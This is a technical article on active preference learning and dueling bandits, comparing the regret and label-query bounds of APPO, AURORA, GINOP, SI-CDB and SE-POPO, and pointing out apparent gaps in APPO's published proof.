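The gap improves this by a factor of Δ. A round's shortfall s is either zero or at least Δ, so s is never more than s²/Δ, which is at most 4β²w²/Δ. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared widths, and the total regret is at most

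(8β²d/Δ) log(1 + nL²B²/d).

With β² of order d/κ², this is Õ(d²/(κ²Δ)), the restored form of the theorem. Ji and colleagues get the same order by bounding the sum of the widths, which gives βd/Γ. The version with squares depends on Γ only through a logarithm, so a threshold lower than necessary requires extra labels but barely changes the regret bound.

All of this holds with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, the error bars are wrong and the learner could keep losing reward in every round. For a fixed δ, the bound on expected regret therefore contains a term δT. Zhang and colleagues note that setting δ = 1/T removes this term but brings back a factor of log T. They add that a known lower bound rules out constant expected regret unless the contexts are sufficiently varied. So regret very probably stops growing in a given run, but expected regret may still grow logarithmically.

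### Two gaps in the published proof

The redrawn pair may be narrower than Γ, so the cap on labels does not follow for the printed algorithm.

The redraw can waste many labels. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 answers, of which 999 have identical features and one, the odd answer, has different features. At the start, the learner requests a label in every round, because the test always finds a pair that includes the odd answer. The label is informative only if the redrawn pair includes the odd answer exactly once, which happens about 0.2% of the time while π is uniform. The other labels compare answers with identical features and leave every width unchanged. The policy update makes the odd answer more likely, but slowly, because the step size η is proportional to Γ.

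The cap fails for the printed algorithm when the number of answers, A, is astronomically large, although it is supposed to hold for any A. Suppose the cap is M labels. With Ji and colleagues' step size, M updates can multiply the odd answer's probability by at most exp(√(M log A/2)). If log A is several times M, this factor is far less than A, so the odd answer's probability, which started at 1/A, stays far below 1. The algorithm will then almost certainly use all M labels before it makes an informative comparison.

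The other gap concerns which prompts receive labels. Because π chooses the answers in labelled rounds, the published proof has to bound how far π falls short of the best policy in those rounds. It first bounds the average shortfall over the whole distribution of prompts, then treats the difference between this average and the shortfall on the labelled prompts as random fluctuation that cancels out over many rounds. But the query rule selects prompts with unfamiliar pairs, so the labelled prompts are not a random sample and the difference need not cancel out.

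For example, suppose 90% of prompts are familiar and π already answers them perfectly, while on the other 10% it falls short by 0.3. The average shortfall over all prompts is 0.03, but if only the unfamiliar prompts trigger requests, the shortfall in labelled rounds is 0.3. This difference of 0.27 accumulates over the labelled rounds. The proof cannot skip the averaging either, because its argument about the policy update is about how π changes on one fixed prompt, whereas each labelled round may bring a different one.

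Labelling the tested pair closes both gaps. Every labelled pair is then wider than Γ, so the cap holds. The inequality r* − r(y¹) ≤ 2βw applies to each prompt separately, so the proof needs no average over prompts and would hold even if an adversary chose them, as in Sekhari and colleagues' setting.

The repair also removes a dependence on the number of answers, A. Ji and colleagues say their regret bound does not depend on A, but the policy update adds a term proportional to √(log A), which the Õ notation hides. For 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, √(log A) is about 33. This term disappears without the policy update.

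The repaired algorithm does not use π, so its guarantee is not evidence that PPO-style updates need few labels. Keeping π and applying the width test to the answer drawn from it would not work, because the learner could have a precise estimate that the drawn answer is poor and still play it without requesting a label.

These objections come from checking the proof against the printed algorithm, and no published correction addresses them. Ji and colleagues' preprint already contains the redraw and the same lemmas. Their February 2025 revision and the abstract they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeat the bounds.

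A smaller error affects anyone implementing the threshold Γ. The lemma that sets Γ gives it as κΔ/(2dι), where ι is a logarithmic factor, but the end of the lemma's proof uses √d in place of d, as does the corresponding theorem for DS-OFUL. The main theorem also gives Γ = Õ(Δ/√d). The printed value is safe because it is lower than necessary, but it raises the query bound's dependence on d from d² to d³.

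### What the second answer would cost

The theorem covers only the first answer's regret, and APPO keeps drawing its second answer at random even after it stops requesting labels. On the example prompt, where a random answer falls 0.28 short of the best on average, the second answers would lose about 2,800 over 10,000 rounds. If a prompt has a single best answer, a random one loses at least Δ(1 − 1/A) on average, so two-action regret grows linearly with T no matter how accurately the learner has estimated the rewards.

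Much of this loss is avoidable because unlabelled rounds don't need a comparison. If the system shows users only the first answer in those rounds, the second answer adds regret only in labelled rounds, by at most 1 each time. Two-action regret would then stop growing, with a bound of order d²/(κ²Δ²), which is worse than the first-action bound by a factor of 1/Δ.

A more careful choice of both answers removes this extra factor. Let *a* be the answer with the highest estimated reward and *b* the answer with the largest optimistic advantage over *a*. The best answer's true advantage over *a* is at most *b*'s optimistic advantage, which is at most βw, where w is the width of the pair, because *b*'s estimated reward is no higher than *a*'s. So *a* falls short of the best by at most βw, and allowing for the error bar once more, *b* falls short by at most 2βw. When 2βΓ is below Δ, both answers are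 optimal in every unlabelled round. The sum over labelled rounds has the same order as before, and the query cap doesn't change. The bounds of d²/(κ²Δ) for regret and d²/(κ²Δ²) for labels therefore hold even when both answers count towards regret, provided that the algorithm no longer chooses its comparison answer at random.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for reward functions that need not be linear. Its algorithm picks the first answer greedily and the second optimistically. The paper bounds the regret of both answers, but it has no query bound because the algorithm requests a label in every round. It argues that the second answer matters even to someone who cares only about the first, because a comparison with a much worse answer has a nearly certain result. If two rewards differ by 5, the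 better answer wins 99.3% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and the slope of the win-probability curve is only 0.0066, so the label gives very little information about the size of the difference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the curve never gets nearly so flat and choosing the second answer at random does little harm in this respect, but on a wider reward scale it can waste most of the labels.

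## When the gap is unknown, tiny or absent

APPO's threshold Γ depends on the gap Δ, so the user has to supply a value for Δ before the first prompt arrives. If that value is too low, APPO wastes labels. For example, a guess of 0.01 when the gap is 0.05 makes the query bound 25 times as large. A guess that is too high can be worse. If the guess is 0.05 and the gap is 0.01, the learner may keep playing an answer that is 0.01 to 0.05 worse than the best, without ever requesting a label. Over a million such rounds, its regret would be between 10,000 and 50,000.

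Ji and colleagues suggest finding Δ by grid search, trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Each trial is a separate run with its own labels and regret. The best value is also hard to identify because unlabelled rounds give no feedback. Detecting a shortfall of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons, so checking the guess can use as many labels as a wide threshold saved.

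### Do language tasks have a gap?

Ji and colleagues call the assumption of a positive gap mild. They argue that people can hardly distinguish answers of almost equal quality, so such answers can count as joint best and only clearly worse answers matter for the gap. They also point out that in UltraFeedback-binarized, a dataset of rated answers used in their experiments, the smallest difference between ratings is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, that would be a gap of 0.05.

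The rating figure may reflect the scale more than the answers. If raters mark in half-points, any non-zero difference is at least 0.5, however close the two answers are. The data set also contains only a few answers per prompt, whereas the gap in the theorem is a minimum over all possible answers to all possible prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 answers whose rewards are spread at random between 0 and 1. The best answer then beats the runner-up by about 0.001 on average. Across 1,000 such prompts, the smallest margin is typically about 0.000001. The factor 1/Δ² in the query bound is 400 for a gap of 0.05 but 10¹² for a gap of 0.000001.

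Treating near-ties as joint best removes these tiny gaps, but it also lets the learner play any answer in the top group. If the group includes everything within 0.01 of the best, the learner can lose up to 0.01 in every round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. Regret can then grow in proportion to T, even though the theorem's bound on it does not grow with T.

In the Bradley–Terry model, even a tiny reward difference affects people's choices on average, so it can't be dismissed as unnoticeable. With a difference of 0.01, the better answer wins 50.25% of comparisons. If people really cannot perceive differences below a certain size, the link function is flat there, so its smallest slope κ is zero and the bounds, which grow like 1/κ², are infinite. Rounding the rewards so that near-ties become exact ties doesn't help, since a rounded linear function is no longer linear. Ji and colleagues' argument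 is plausible as a description of people, but their theorem does not cover people who behave that way.

Other work on dueling bandits has the same difficulty. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the smallest gap in the whole problem, and notes that this is coarser than an earlier bound with an instance-dependent gap. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies continuous actions, where some actions are always almost as good as the best. Regret then depends on the "zooming dimension", which measures how large the region of nearly optimal actions is. This may describe language better, since most prompts have many good answers.

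### AURORA: ask only if the best answer is in dispute

AURORA, the algorithm that Sekhari and colleagues propose for contextual dueling bandits, does not need Δ as an input. It starts with a class of preference functions that score, between −1 and 1, how much better one answer is than another. With a linear reward, each list of weights defines one such function. AURORA also uses a regression routine that makes a new prediction function after every label. The theory assumes that this routine's total loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most Υ.

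Each round has four steps:

1. Keep every function that has stayed close to the routine's predictions on the labelled pairs. The squared differences may add up to at most a limit β_S.
2. Find the answer that each remaining function ranks first for the new prompt. These answers are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, play it in both slots without a label.
4. If there are several, draw two of them independently, request a label and pass it to the routine.

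Sekhari and colleagues write the limit as β. The subscript in β_S distinguishes it from APPO's confidence radius β. The limit applies to a sum of squares, so β_S corresponds to β². With high probability, the true preference function is never ruled out. If only one candidate answer remains, it must then be the best one, so unlabelled rounds have no regret even when both answers count towards it.

The earlier prompt with a plain, a correct and a concise answer shows how this differs from APPO's width test. Suppose the remaining functions put the weight on correctness between 0.5 and 0.9 and the weight on concision between 0.1 and 0.4. The correct answer's lead over the concise one could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48, but every remaining function ranks the correct answer first, so AURORA doesn't request a label. APPO might request one if it drew the concise answer for comparison, because the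 error bar on that pair is about 0.21 and, with a gap of 0.36, APPO labels pairs whose error bar is 0.18 or more.

The situation is reversed for near-ties. APPO stops requesting labels once the uncertainty about a pair is small enough, regardless of which answer is ahead. AURORA continues until one answer is identified as better. If two answers with different features are exactly equally good, that may never happen, and AURORA may request a label every time the prompt appears. Sekhari and colleagues' main theorem excludes this case by assuming a unique best answer for every prompt.

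### How AURORA limits regret without a gap

AURORA has two ways of drawing pairs, and it starts with the one that gives all candidates the same probability, which is good for exploration. It also keeps a running total of how much the remaining functions disagree. Each labelled round adds the largest disagreement between any two of these functions about any pair of candidates. No candidate can fall short of the best answer by more than this amount, so the total is a pessimistic estimate of the regret per slot.

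When the total reaches √(AT/β_S), AURORA switches permanently to a more cautious rule called inverse gap weighting. For preferences that come from a reward function, an answer whose estimated reward is g below the top one gets probability 1/(A + γg), where γ is also √(AT/β_S). The top answer gets the remaining probability, so AURORA mostly plays that answer while still testing the others. With three answers and γ = 100, an answer that trails by 0.1 gets a probability of about 8%, and one that trails by 0.5 gets about 2%.

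Writing dim for the eluder dimension, Sekhari and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability,

Regret ≤ min{√(ATβ_S), A²β_S²·dim/Δ},

Queries ≤ min{T, A³β_S³·dim²/Δ²}.

The first term in each bound holds even without a gap. The second applies automatically if the gap Δ is large enough, since the algorithm never uses Δ.

If there are several candidates, at least one remaining function ranks some other answer at least as high as the true best. The true function puts the best answer ahead by at least Δ, so the two functions differ by at least Δ on that pair. The eluder dimension limits the number of labels on pairs with such a large disagreement to at most (4β_S/Δ² + 1)·dim, which gives the gap-dependent terms.

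AURORA draws its two answers at random from the candidates, so not every label is on the disputed pair. The chance of drawing that pair is at least 1/A², which gives a query bound of about 10A²β_S·dim/Δ² for runs in which the switch never happens. The remaining factors in the printed bound come from runs in which the switch does happen. Sekhari and colleagues show that a switch is possible only if T is below roughly A³β_S³·dim²/Δ², and they bound the number of labels in those runs by T. For larger T, the smaller bound applies.

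AURORA could avoid the factor A² in those runs by always comparing the two candidates that the remaining functions disagree about most. Every labelled pair would then have a disagreement of at least Δ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Saha for linear rewards that selects the most informative pair of plausible winners in this way, but it requests a label in every round.

The constants are large. Sekhari and colleagues set

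β_S = 4Υ/κ + ((16 + 24κ)/κ²) log(4 log T/δ),

where κ is again the smallest slope of the link function (they call it α). For a million rounds with κ = 0.197 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 3,760. On a problem with three answers, a gap of 0.36 and an eluder dimension of 2, even the smaller query bound is then above 5 million, more than the number of rounds.

### When only some prompts have small gaps

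Sekhari and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which a few prompts with near-ties do not spoil the whole bound. Choose any cut-off ε, and let T_ε be the number of rounds whose prompt has a gap of at most ε. Without any change to AURORA, the gap-dependent terms become

Regret: T_ε·β_S + A²β_S²·dim/ε,

Queries: T_ε²·β_S/A + A³β_S³·dim²/ε².

The bounds hold for every ε at once, so one can pick the value that makes them smallest.

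Suppose 100 of a million prompts have gaps below 0.01. Ignoring everything except T_ε and ε, the regret is about 100 + 1/0.01 = 200, and the number of labels is about 100² + 1/0.01² = 20,000. These figures stay the same however small the 100 gaps are, even if some are zero, which makes this theorem more useful than the main one for prompts with tied answers.

The query bound includes the square of T_ε, the number of prompts with small gaps, which limits the savings. If 1% of the million prompts have small gaps, T_ε is 10,000 and its square is 100 million, so the bound is no better than labelling every round. On this rough count, the bound falls below a million labels only if fewer than about 1,000 prompts, or one in a thousand, have small gaps. The term is squared because these prompts, besides triggering up to T_ε labels themselves, add to the running total of disagreement and can cause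 the switch to inverse gap weighting. After the switch, AURORA rarely draws candidates that look poor, so it may take a long time to rule them out, and the proof can limit the number of labels only to T.

Whether the regret bound improves on √T also depends on how common small gaps are. If the share of prompts with a gap below ε is about ε, then T_ε is εT, and the best choice of ε again gives a bound of order √T. If the share is about ε², the bound falls to order T^(1/3). For a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000.

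### A fair comparison with APPO

Ji and colleagues say that APPO removes the dependence on A from AURORA's regret bound and improves the query bound by a factor of A³. That is right for the printed bounds, but the two theorems make different assumptions and count different things:

| | APPO | AURORA |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ | User must supply it | Not needed |
| Prompts | Independent draws from a fixed distribution | An adversary may choose them |
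| Regret | First answer only | Both answers |
| Tied best answers | Allowed | Excluded from the main theorem |
| Reward | Linear | Any class with a small eluder dimension |
| Regret for linear rewards | d²/Δ | A²d³/Δ |
| Queries for linear rewards | d²/Δ² | A³d⁵/Δ² |
| Regret if there is no gap | Can grow in proportion to T | √(ATβ_S) |

The last three rows leave out κ and logarithmic factors. AURORA's query bound matches APPO's only in its short form, d²/Δ², which omits A and β_S. For linear rewards, Υ is of order d log T, so β_S grows with d and the full query bound contains d⁵. For runs long enough to rule out the switch, the bounds improve to A²d²/Δ for regret and A²d²/Δ² for queries, with the same dependence on d as APPO's.

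The remaining difference is a factor of A², which is 64 with eight sampled answers per prompt. If A counts every answer a language model could write, AURORA's bounds are useless. But the factor comes from drawing pairs at random, and comparing the most disputed pair would remove it. For linear rewards, the query bound would then be of order d²/Δ² without any knowledge of Δ, for adversarial prompts and with both answers counted. APPO's theorem would still have two advantages, because it tolerates ties and its bounds do not grow with log T. APPO is also easier to run because it computes widths from one d × d matrix, while AURORA has to work out which answers any remaining function could rank first. Sekhari and colleagues leave a practical implementation of AURORA to future work.

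### Learning from an expert's preferences

Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to imitation learning, in which a learner takes H steps per episode and an expert judges its options at each step. The extension, AURORAE, runs a separate copy of AURORA for each of the H steps. At each step, the corresponding copy proposes two actions and decides whether to request a label. The learner then takes one of the two actions at random and moves to the next state.

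The expert prefers the action that would lead to the higher total reward if the expert took over immediately afterwards. This may differ from the action the expert would take. Suppose an expert always turns left at a junction and earns 0.5 from there, but would earn 0.7 after turning right. When asked to compare the two, the expert will tend to prefer turning right. A learner that copies the expert's actions, as in the older method DAgger, would turn left.

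The regret of AURORAE is the expert's total reward minus the learner's. Its regret bound is H times AURORA's, minus the sum, over the states the learner visits, of the most that a single deviation from the expert's policy would gain there. In the example, each visit to the junction adds 0.2 to this sum. When the sum is large enough, the bound is negative and the learner is guaranteed to outperform the expert. The query bound is H times AURORA's. The gap-dependent bounds also require the best action to be unique and to lead by at least Δ in every state and at every step, which is a stronger condition than in a single-step task.

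### Why low regret requires many labels

No algorithm can avoid the factor 1/Δ². Suppose a prompt has two answers, and there are two possible worlds. Answer 1 is better by Δ in the first world, and answer 2 is better by Δ in the second. In the Bradley–Terry model, answer 1 wins a comparison with probability about 1/2 + Δ/4 in the first world and 1/2 − Δ/4 in the second, so a single label provides very little evidence about which world is real. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two label distributions, which measures this evidence, is Δ·tanh(Δ/2), and this is at most Δ²/2.

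After n labels, the evidence adds up to at most nΔ²/2. While this total is small, the learner has to behave almost identically in both worlds, and whatever it does is wrong in one of them. A standard inequality makes this precise for first-action regret over T rounds:

regret in world 1 + regret in world 2 ≥ (TΔ/4)·exp(−nΔ²/2).

With a million rounds and Δ = 0.01, a learner that uses 1,000 labels has regret of at least 1,190 in one of the two worlds. With 20,000 labels the minimum is 460, and with 100,000 it is 8.

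The hardest gap for a worst-case guarantee is Δ = 1/√n, where the inequality gives a regret of at least 0.076·T/√n in one of the worlds. So over a million rounds, any learner with 1,000 labels has a regret of at least 2,400 on some problem. Halving the guaranteed regret requires about four times as many labels. A guarantee of T^(1−a), for some a between 0 and 1/2, requires at least on the order of T^(2a) labels.

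Sekhari and colleagues prove this for A answers. If an algorithm guarantees an expected regret of order √A·T^(1−a) on every problem, there is a problem with a gap of order √A·T^(−a) on which it needs at least on the order of T^(2a) labels. Their proof starts from ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward. A bandit learner can imitate preference labels by playing two actions in turn and noting which earned more. A dueling algorithm that beat the limit would therefore also beat the corresponding limit for ordinary bandits. (The printed proof contains slips in its constants, but they don't affect the order.)

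At a = 1/2, the lower bound on the number of labels is of order T. An algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret, of order √T, must therefore request labels in a constant fraction of rounds on some problems, so AURORA can save labels only on easier ones.

A second lower bound applies to any algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem. For any gap Δ, there is a problem with that gap on which such an algorithm needs on the order of (A/Δ²) log T labels. APPO's bound on labels does not grow with T, which is consistent with this result because APPO gets Δ in advance and so doesn't have to do well on problems with smaller gaps. It also fails with a fixed probability δ, in which case its regret can grow in proportion to T.

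These lower bounds match AURORA's dependence on Δ and T up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on A might be improvable, since the lower bound on labels has a factor of A and the upper bound has a factor of A³.

### Trading regret for labels without a gap

A width threshold achieves the same trade-off without assuming anything about gaps. In the repaired version of APPO, which labels the pair it tests, we can choose Γ according to how much regret per round is acceptable. In an unlabelled round, the first answer falls short of the best by at most the tolerance ε = 2βΓ, so over T rounds the unlabelled rounds add at most εT to the regret.

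Neither the cap of about d/Γ² labels nor the bound of order βd/Γ on the regret in labelled rounds relies on a gap, so both still hold. With Γ = ε/(2β) and β² of order d/κ², the totals are

Regret ≤ εT + Õ(d²/(κ²ε)),

Queries ≤ Õ(d²/(κ²ε²)).

Setting ε = T^(−a) gives regret of order T^(1−a) and T^(2a) labels, as in the lower bound. For a million rounds, with all constants and the factor d²/κ² left out, the options look like this:

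| a | Tolerance ε | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2/5 | 0.004 | 4,000 | 63,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first 1,000 labels reduce the regret from as much as a million to about 31,600. Going from 63,000 labels to a million reduces it by only another 3,000. But with ten features and κ = 0.2, the missing factor d²/κ² is 2,500, which would raise the 1,000 labels to 2.5 million.

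If the gap is larger than ε, the εT term disappears, as in APPO's theorem. With ε = 0.01 and a true gap of 0.02, the regret in these units would be about 100 instead of 10,100. A user who doesn't know Δ can therefore set ε based on how many labels they can collect. If the gap is large enough, regret stops growing, and otherwise the loss per unlabelled round is at most ε. AURORA has no such setting and is designed for √T regret, even if that means labelling every round. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' GINOP, a gap-free algorithm for general reward functions, also has regret of order √T and uses a label in every round. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) achieves the same trade-off in T for tasks with many steps.

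A fixed cost per label determines the best point on this curve. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a learner that incurs a cost c each time it observes a reward, and adds this cost to the regret. With the rates above, the total is εT + c/ε². It is smallest at ε = (2c/T)^(1/3), and this minimum grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds and a cost of 0.1 per label, the best tolerance is about 0.006, with 29,000 labels and a total of 8,800. Ji and colleagues cite a guarantee of the same order that Tucker and colleagues proved in 2023 for bandits with costly observations.

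The limit applies to noisy labels on pairs, and more informative queries can achieve lower regret. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), each query reveals the best action for the current round. With k queries, the regret is of order min{T/√k, T²/k²}, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the same as for pairwise labels, but the second is smaller once k exceeds T^(2/3). With 100,000 queries over a million rounds, the two terms are about 3,200 and 100. But the annotator must be able to name the best of all possible answers, and Sekhari and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because experts often find that too hard.

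## How the choice model and the reward model change the bounds

APPO's bound on the number of labels contains the factor 1/κ², where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. The examples so far used a κ of about 0.2, which is correct if reward differences never exceed 1. For the logistic curve, 1/κ equals e^z + 2 + e^(−z), where z is the largest possible reward difference, so 1/κ grows exponentially with z.

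| Largest reward difference | How often the better answer wins | 1/κ | 1/κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

Large differences in reward occur in practice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions with only one correct answer, where nearly every judge will prefer a right answer to a wrong one.

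The factor grows because a nearly certain judgement carries little information about the size of the difference. Telling a difference of 5 from one of 6 takes about 49 times as many labels as telling 0 from 1, and telling 10 from 11 takes about 7,200 times as many.

The factor 1/κ² can be misleading because a learner that wants the best answer rarely needs to know exactly how bad a terrible one is. Suppose all rewards become ten times as large, so their range grows from 1 to 10. Two answers that differed by 0.1 now differ by 1, and the better one wins 73% of the time instead of 52%. The larger gap alone would divide APPO's query bound by 100, but 1/κ² becomes about 19 million times as large. The bound therefore ends up about 190,000 times as large, even though every comparison has become more decisive.

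The value of κ also depends on the far ends of the curve, which data can hardly determine. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) lists the cumulative Gaussian curve as another standard link function. With suitable scaling, it stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere. Both curves give a 1/κ of about 5 at a reward difference of 1, but at a difference of 10 the Gaussian curve gives 140 million and the logistic curve gives 22,000.

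### Comparing good answers with each other

If both answers in a pair are nearly the best, their rewards are close and the logistic slope is near its maximum of 1/4. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this in GINOP, which they published in September 2026. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function f̂ to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function in the class that explains the labels almost as well.
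3. For each pair, compute ω, the largest disagreement between any two remaining functions about the pair's reward difference.
4. Play the pair with the largest f̂(y¹) + f̂(y²) + ω(y¹, y²), and request a label.

GINOP therefore favours pairs whose answers both look good and whose difference is still uncertain. Pairing an answer with itself gives ω = 0, so GINOP does not favour such pairs until late in the run. With high probability, the average regret of the two answers, ρ, is at most ω. Their rewards differ by at most 2ρ, so the slope for the pair stays above 1/4 − ρ/2 and labels are informative whenever regret is low.

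To turn this into a bound, Ben Yahmed and colleagues introduce the locally sensitive eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each new pair can still surprise the learner. A pair counts as a surprise if some reward function fits all the earlier pairs well (its total excess log loss is at most ε²) but misjudges the new pair's reward difference by an amount e, with

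σ′(z)·e² > ε²,

where z is the true difference and σ′ is the slope. An error of 1 thus counts as 0.25 for two equal answers and as only 0.0066 for answers that differ by 5. The ordinary eluder dimension gives both errors the same weight, which brings κ back into the bound.

For linear rewards, GINOP's regret is Õ(d√T + d³/κ). The leading term has the best possible order, whereas several earlier algorithms had d√T/κ.

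The second term is larger than the first until T reaches about d⁴/κ². With ten features and constants left out, that takes about 260,000 rounds for a reward range of 1 and 5 trillion for a range of 10. Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran simulations with 30 actions and only 2,000 rounds, in which GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear rewards. The leading term can't explain this result, because d√T is about 450 in these simulations while d³/κ is at least 4,000. The second term may overstate the regret.

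GINOP chooses from the same actions in every round. SI-CDB, which Zhang and colleagues also published in September 2026, allows a new prompt in each round. For linear rewards between −B and B, its regret is Õ(d√(BT) + d²B²/κ²). The second term now contains 1/κ², so with ten features and B = 5 it is about 1.2 trillion, compared with 22 million for GINOP. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) had already removed 1/κ from the leading term for linear rewards. SI-CDB extends this to general reward functions.

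The two 2026 analyses differ on method. SI-CDB's proof uses the localised eluder dimension from the article *Eluder dimension* (2026), which counts only surprises up to a chosen size. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the original argument works only once the estimate is accurate for every action, which may take a number of rounds proportional to T. SI-CDB's proof seems to avoid this problem because it needs accuracy only on the pairs the algorithm plays, and the number of rounds without it grows only logarithmically.

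### Improving the comparison answer in stages

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential factor in another way. Many methods that collect labels during training compare an answer from the current policy with one from the original model. As the policy improves, the original model's answer loses almost every time, so the labels become uninformative. SE-POPO instead draws the second answer from a comparison policy that stays fixed within each stage. It trains the current policy to beat the comparison policy about as often as the best policy would, then uses the result as the next comparison policy. While the comparison policy is still poor, each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount, so SE-POPO needs about R stages, where R is the reward range.

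SE-POPO returns a policy within ε of the best after Õ(dR⁷/ε²) labels, where Õ also hides the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. This bound is polynomial in R, but ignoring constants, R⁷ exceeds e^R for every range R from 2 to 21. It improves on a bound that grows like 1/κ², or about e^(2R), once R reaches about 7. The main theorem also assumes that the win probability itself is linear in known features, which is generally false for a linear reward with a logistic link.

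Chen and colleagues tested the underlying idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the judge. After two rounds of training, the policy beat the original model 87% of the time, whether both answers in each pair came from the current policy or one came from the original model. But the average reward was −3.35 in the first case and −4.09 in the second, a difference the win rate didn't show because the original model was a weak opponent. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that, like SE-POPO, avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in win probabilities.

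### Does the number of labels still depend on κ?

GINOP and SI-CDB request a label in every round, and neither comes with a query bound. However, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' lemmas suggest one for linear rewards. Suppose GINOP requests a label only when ω is at least Δ/2 for the chosen pair. In an unlabelled round, average regret is then below Δ/2. A single suboptimal answer would already raise it to Δ/2, so both answers must be optimal. The labelled rounds can be counted in two groups:

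- If average regret is above 1/4, so is ω. The sum of ω² over all labelled rounds is at most about d³/κ, so there are at most about 16d³/κ of these rounds.
- If average regret is at most 1/4, the slope is at least 1/8. The sum of slope times ω² is at most about d³, with no factor of 1/κ, so there are at most about 32d³/Δ² of these rounds.

The total is of order d³/Δ² + d³/κ, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the reward range. With ten features (d = 10), a reward range of 10 and a gap Δ of 0.5, this is about 22 million, compared with 190 billion for APPO's d²/(κ²Δ²). With rewards between 0 and 1, APPO's bound is smaller if d is above about 26. This calculation is not a published theorem. It assumes that the learner knows Δ, and its second term still depends on κ.

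The range matters much less in a bound for a related problem that does not involve regret. In *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*, Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025) study a learner that chooses which points of a fixed data set to label and must then predict the probability of each label. The number of labels their algorithm needs is at most d² times a polynomial in m, where m is the number the best possible algorithm would need. The sizes of the weights and features appear in this bound only inside logarithms, although m may also depend on them. The error is measured in probabilities, so mistaking a reward difference of 10 for one of 11 adds little to it.

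### What replaces d when rewards are not linear

APPO needs a feature map φ that is known in advance and stays fixed. For a general class of reward functions, two quantities take the place of d. One is the logarithm of the covering number, which is roughly the number of meaningfully different functions in the class. It determines how many labels the learner needs to avoid fitting noise. The other is the eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) defines it through sequences of points x₁, x₂, … such that for each xᵢ there is a function fᵢ with

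|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε²,

where f* is the true function. Each fᵢ is nearly right on all earlier points and wrong on the next one. The dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence, for this or any larger value of ε.

For linear functions, both quantities are about d, up to logarithms. For other classes, the first can be small while the second is large. Suppose all A answers have reward 0, but the learner knows only that at most one has reward 1. The class contains only A + 1 functions, so the logarithm of its size is small, but its eluder dimension is A because any untested answer could still have reward 1. A bound for general reward functions is therefore useful only if labels on some answers give information about others.

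For rewards modelled by neural networks, *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) replaces d with an "effective dimension" d̃ and improves an earlier dueling-bandit bound from d̃√T/κ to d̃√(T/κ). With a reward range of 10, this reduces the factor due to κ from 22,000 to about 150.

Changing the objective can remove the eluder dimension from the regret bound. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) does this for objectives that subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under such a penalty gives some probability to every answer that the reference model might produce, so it explores without an exploration bonus. Regret here is the shortfall from the best penalised policy, which may itself choose suboptimal answers.

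### Rewards that are only roughly linear

Suppose the reward differs from a linear function by up to ζ. After n observations, this error can shift the estimate for an action by up to ζ√n times the action's width. In DS-OFUL, the source of APPO's threshold, n is at most about d/Γ², and the width in later rounds is at most Γ. The shift is therefore at most

ζ × √(d/Γ²) × Γ = ζ√d,

whatever the threshold. In their 2023 article on DS-OFUL, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap-dependent regret bound of d²/Δ survives if ζ is below about Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

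They also prove that larger errors can make the linear model useless. If ζ is at least 3Δ√(8 log A/(d − 1)), then on some problems every algorithm with a sublinear regret guarantee loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions, A. A language model has so many possible answers that training would never reach that many rounds. But for 100-token answers and large d, the lower bound applies only when ζ is above about 280Δ/√d, which leaves a wide range of errors that neither theorem covers.

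Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, where the learner had to choose the cat. Each photograph had 512 features from a neural network. The gap was 1, so Δ/√d was about 0.044. To control ζ, they kept only photographs that a linear function could score to within ζ of the right value:

| Largest error ζ | Share of photographs kept |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% |
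| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 83% |

SupLinUCB, an older algorithm that needs to know neither Δ nor ζ, stopped accumulating regret when ζ was at most 0.1, so the theoretical limit was somewhat stricter than necessary. At ζ = 0.5, DS-OFUL did much worse at every threshold tested. Most of the photographs were therefore too far from linear for the guarantee to apply, even though the task was easy.

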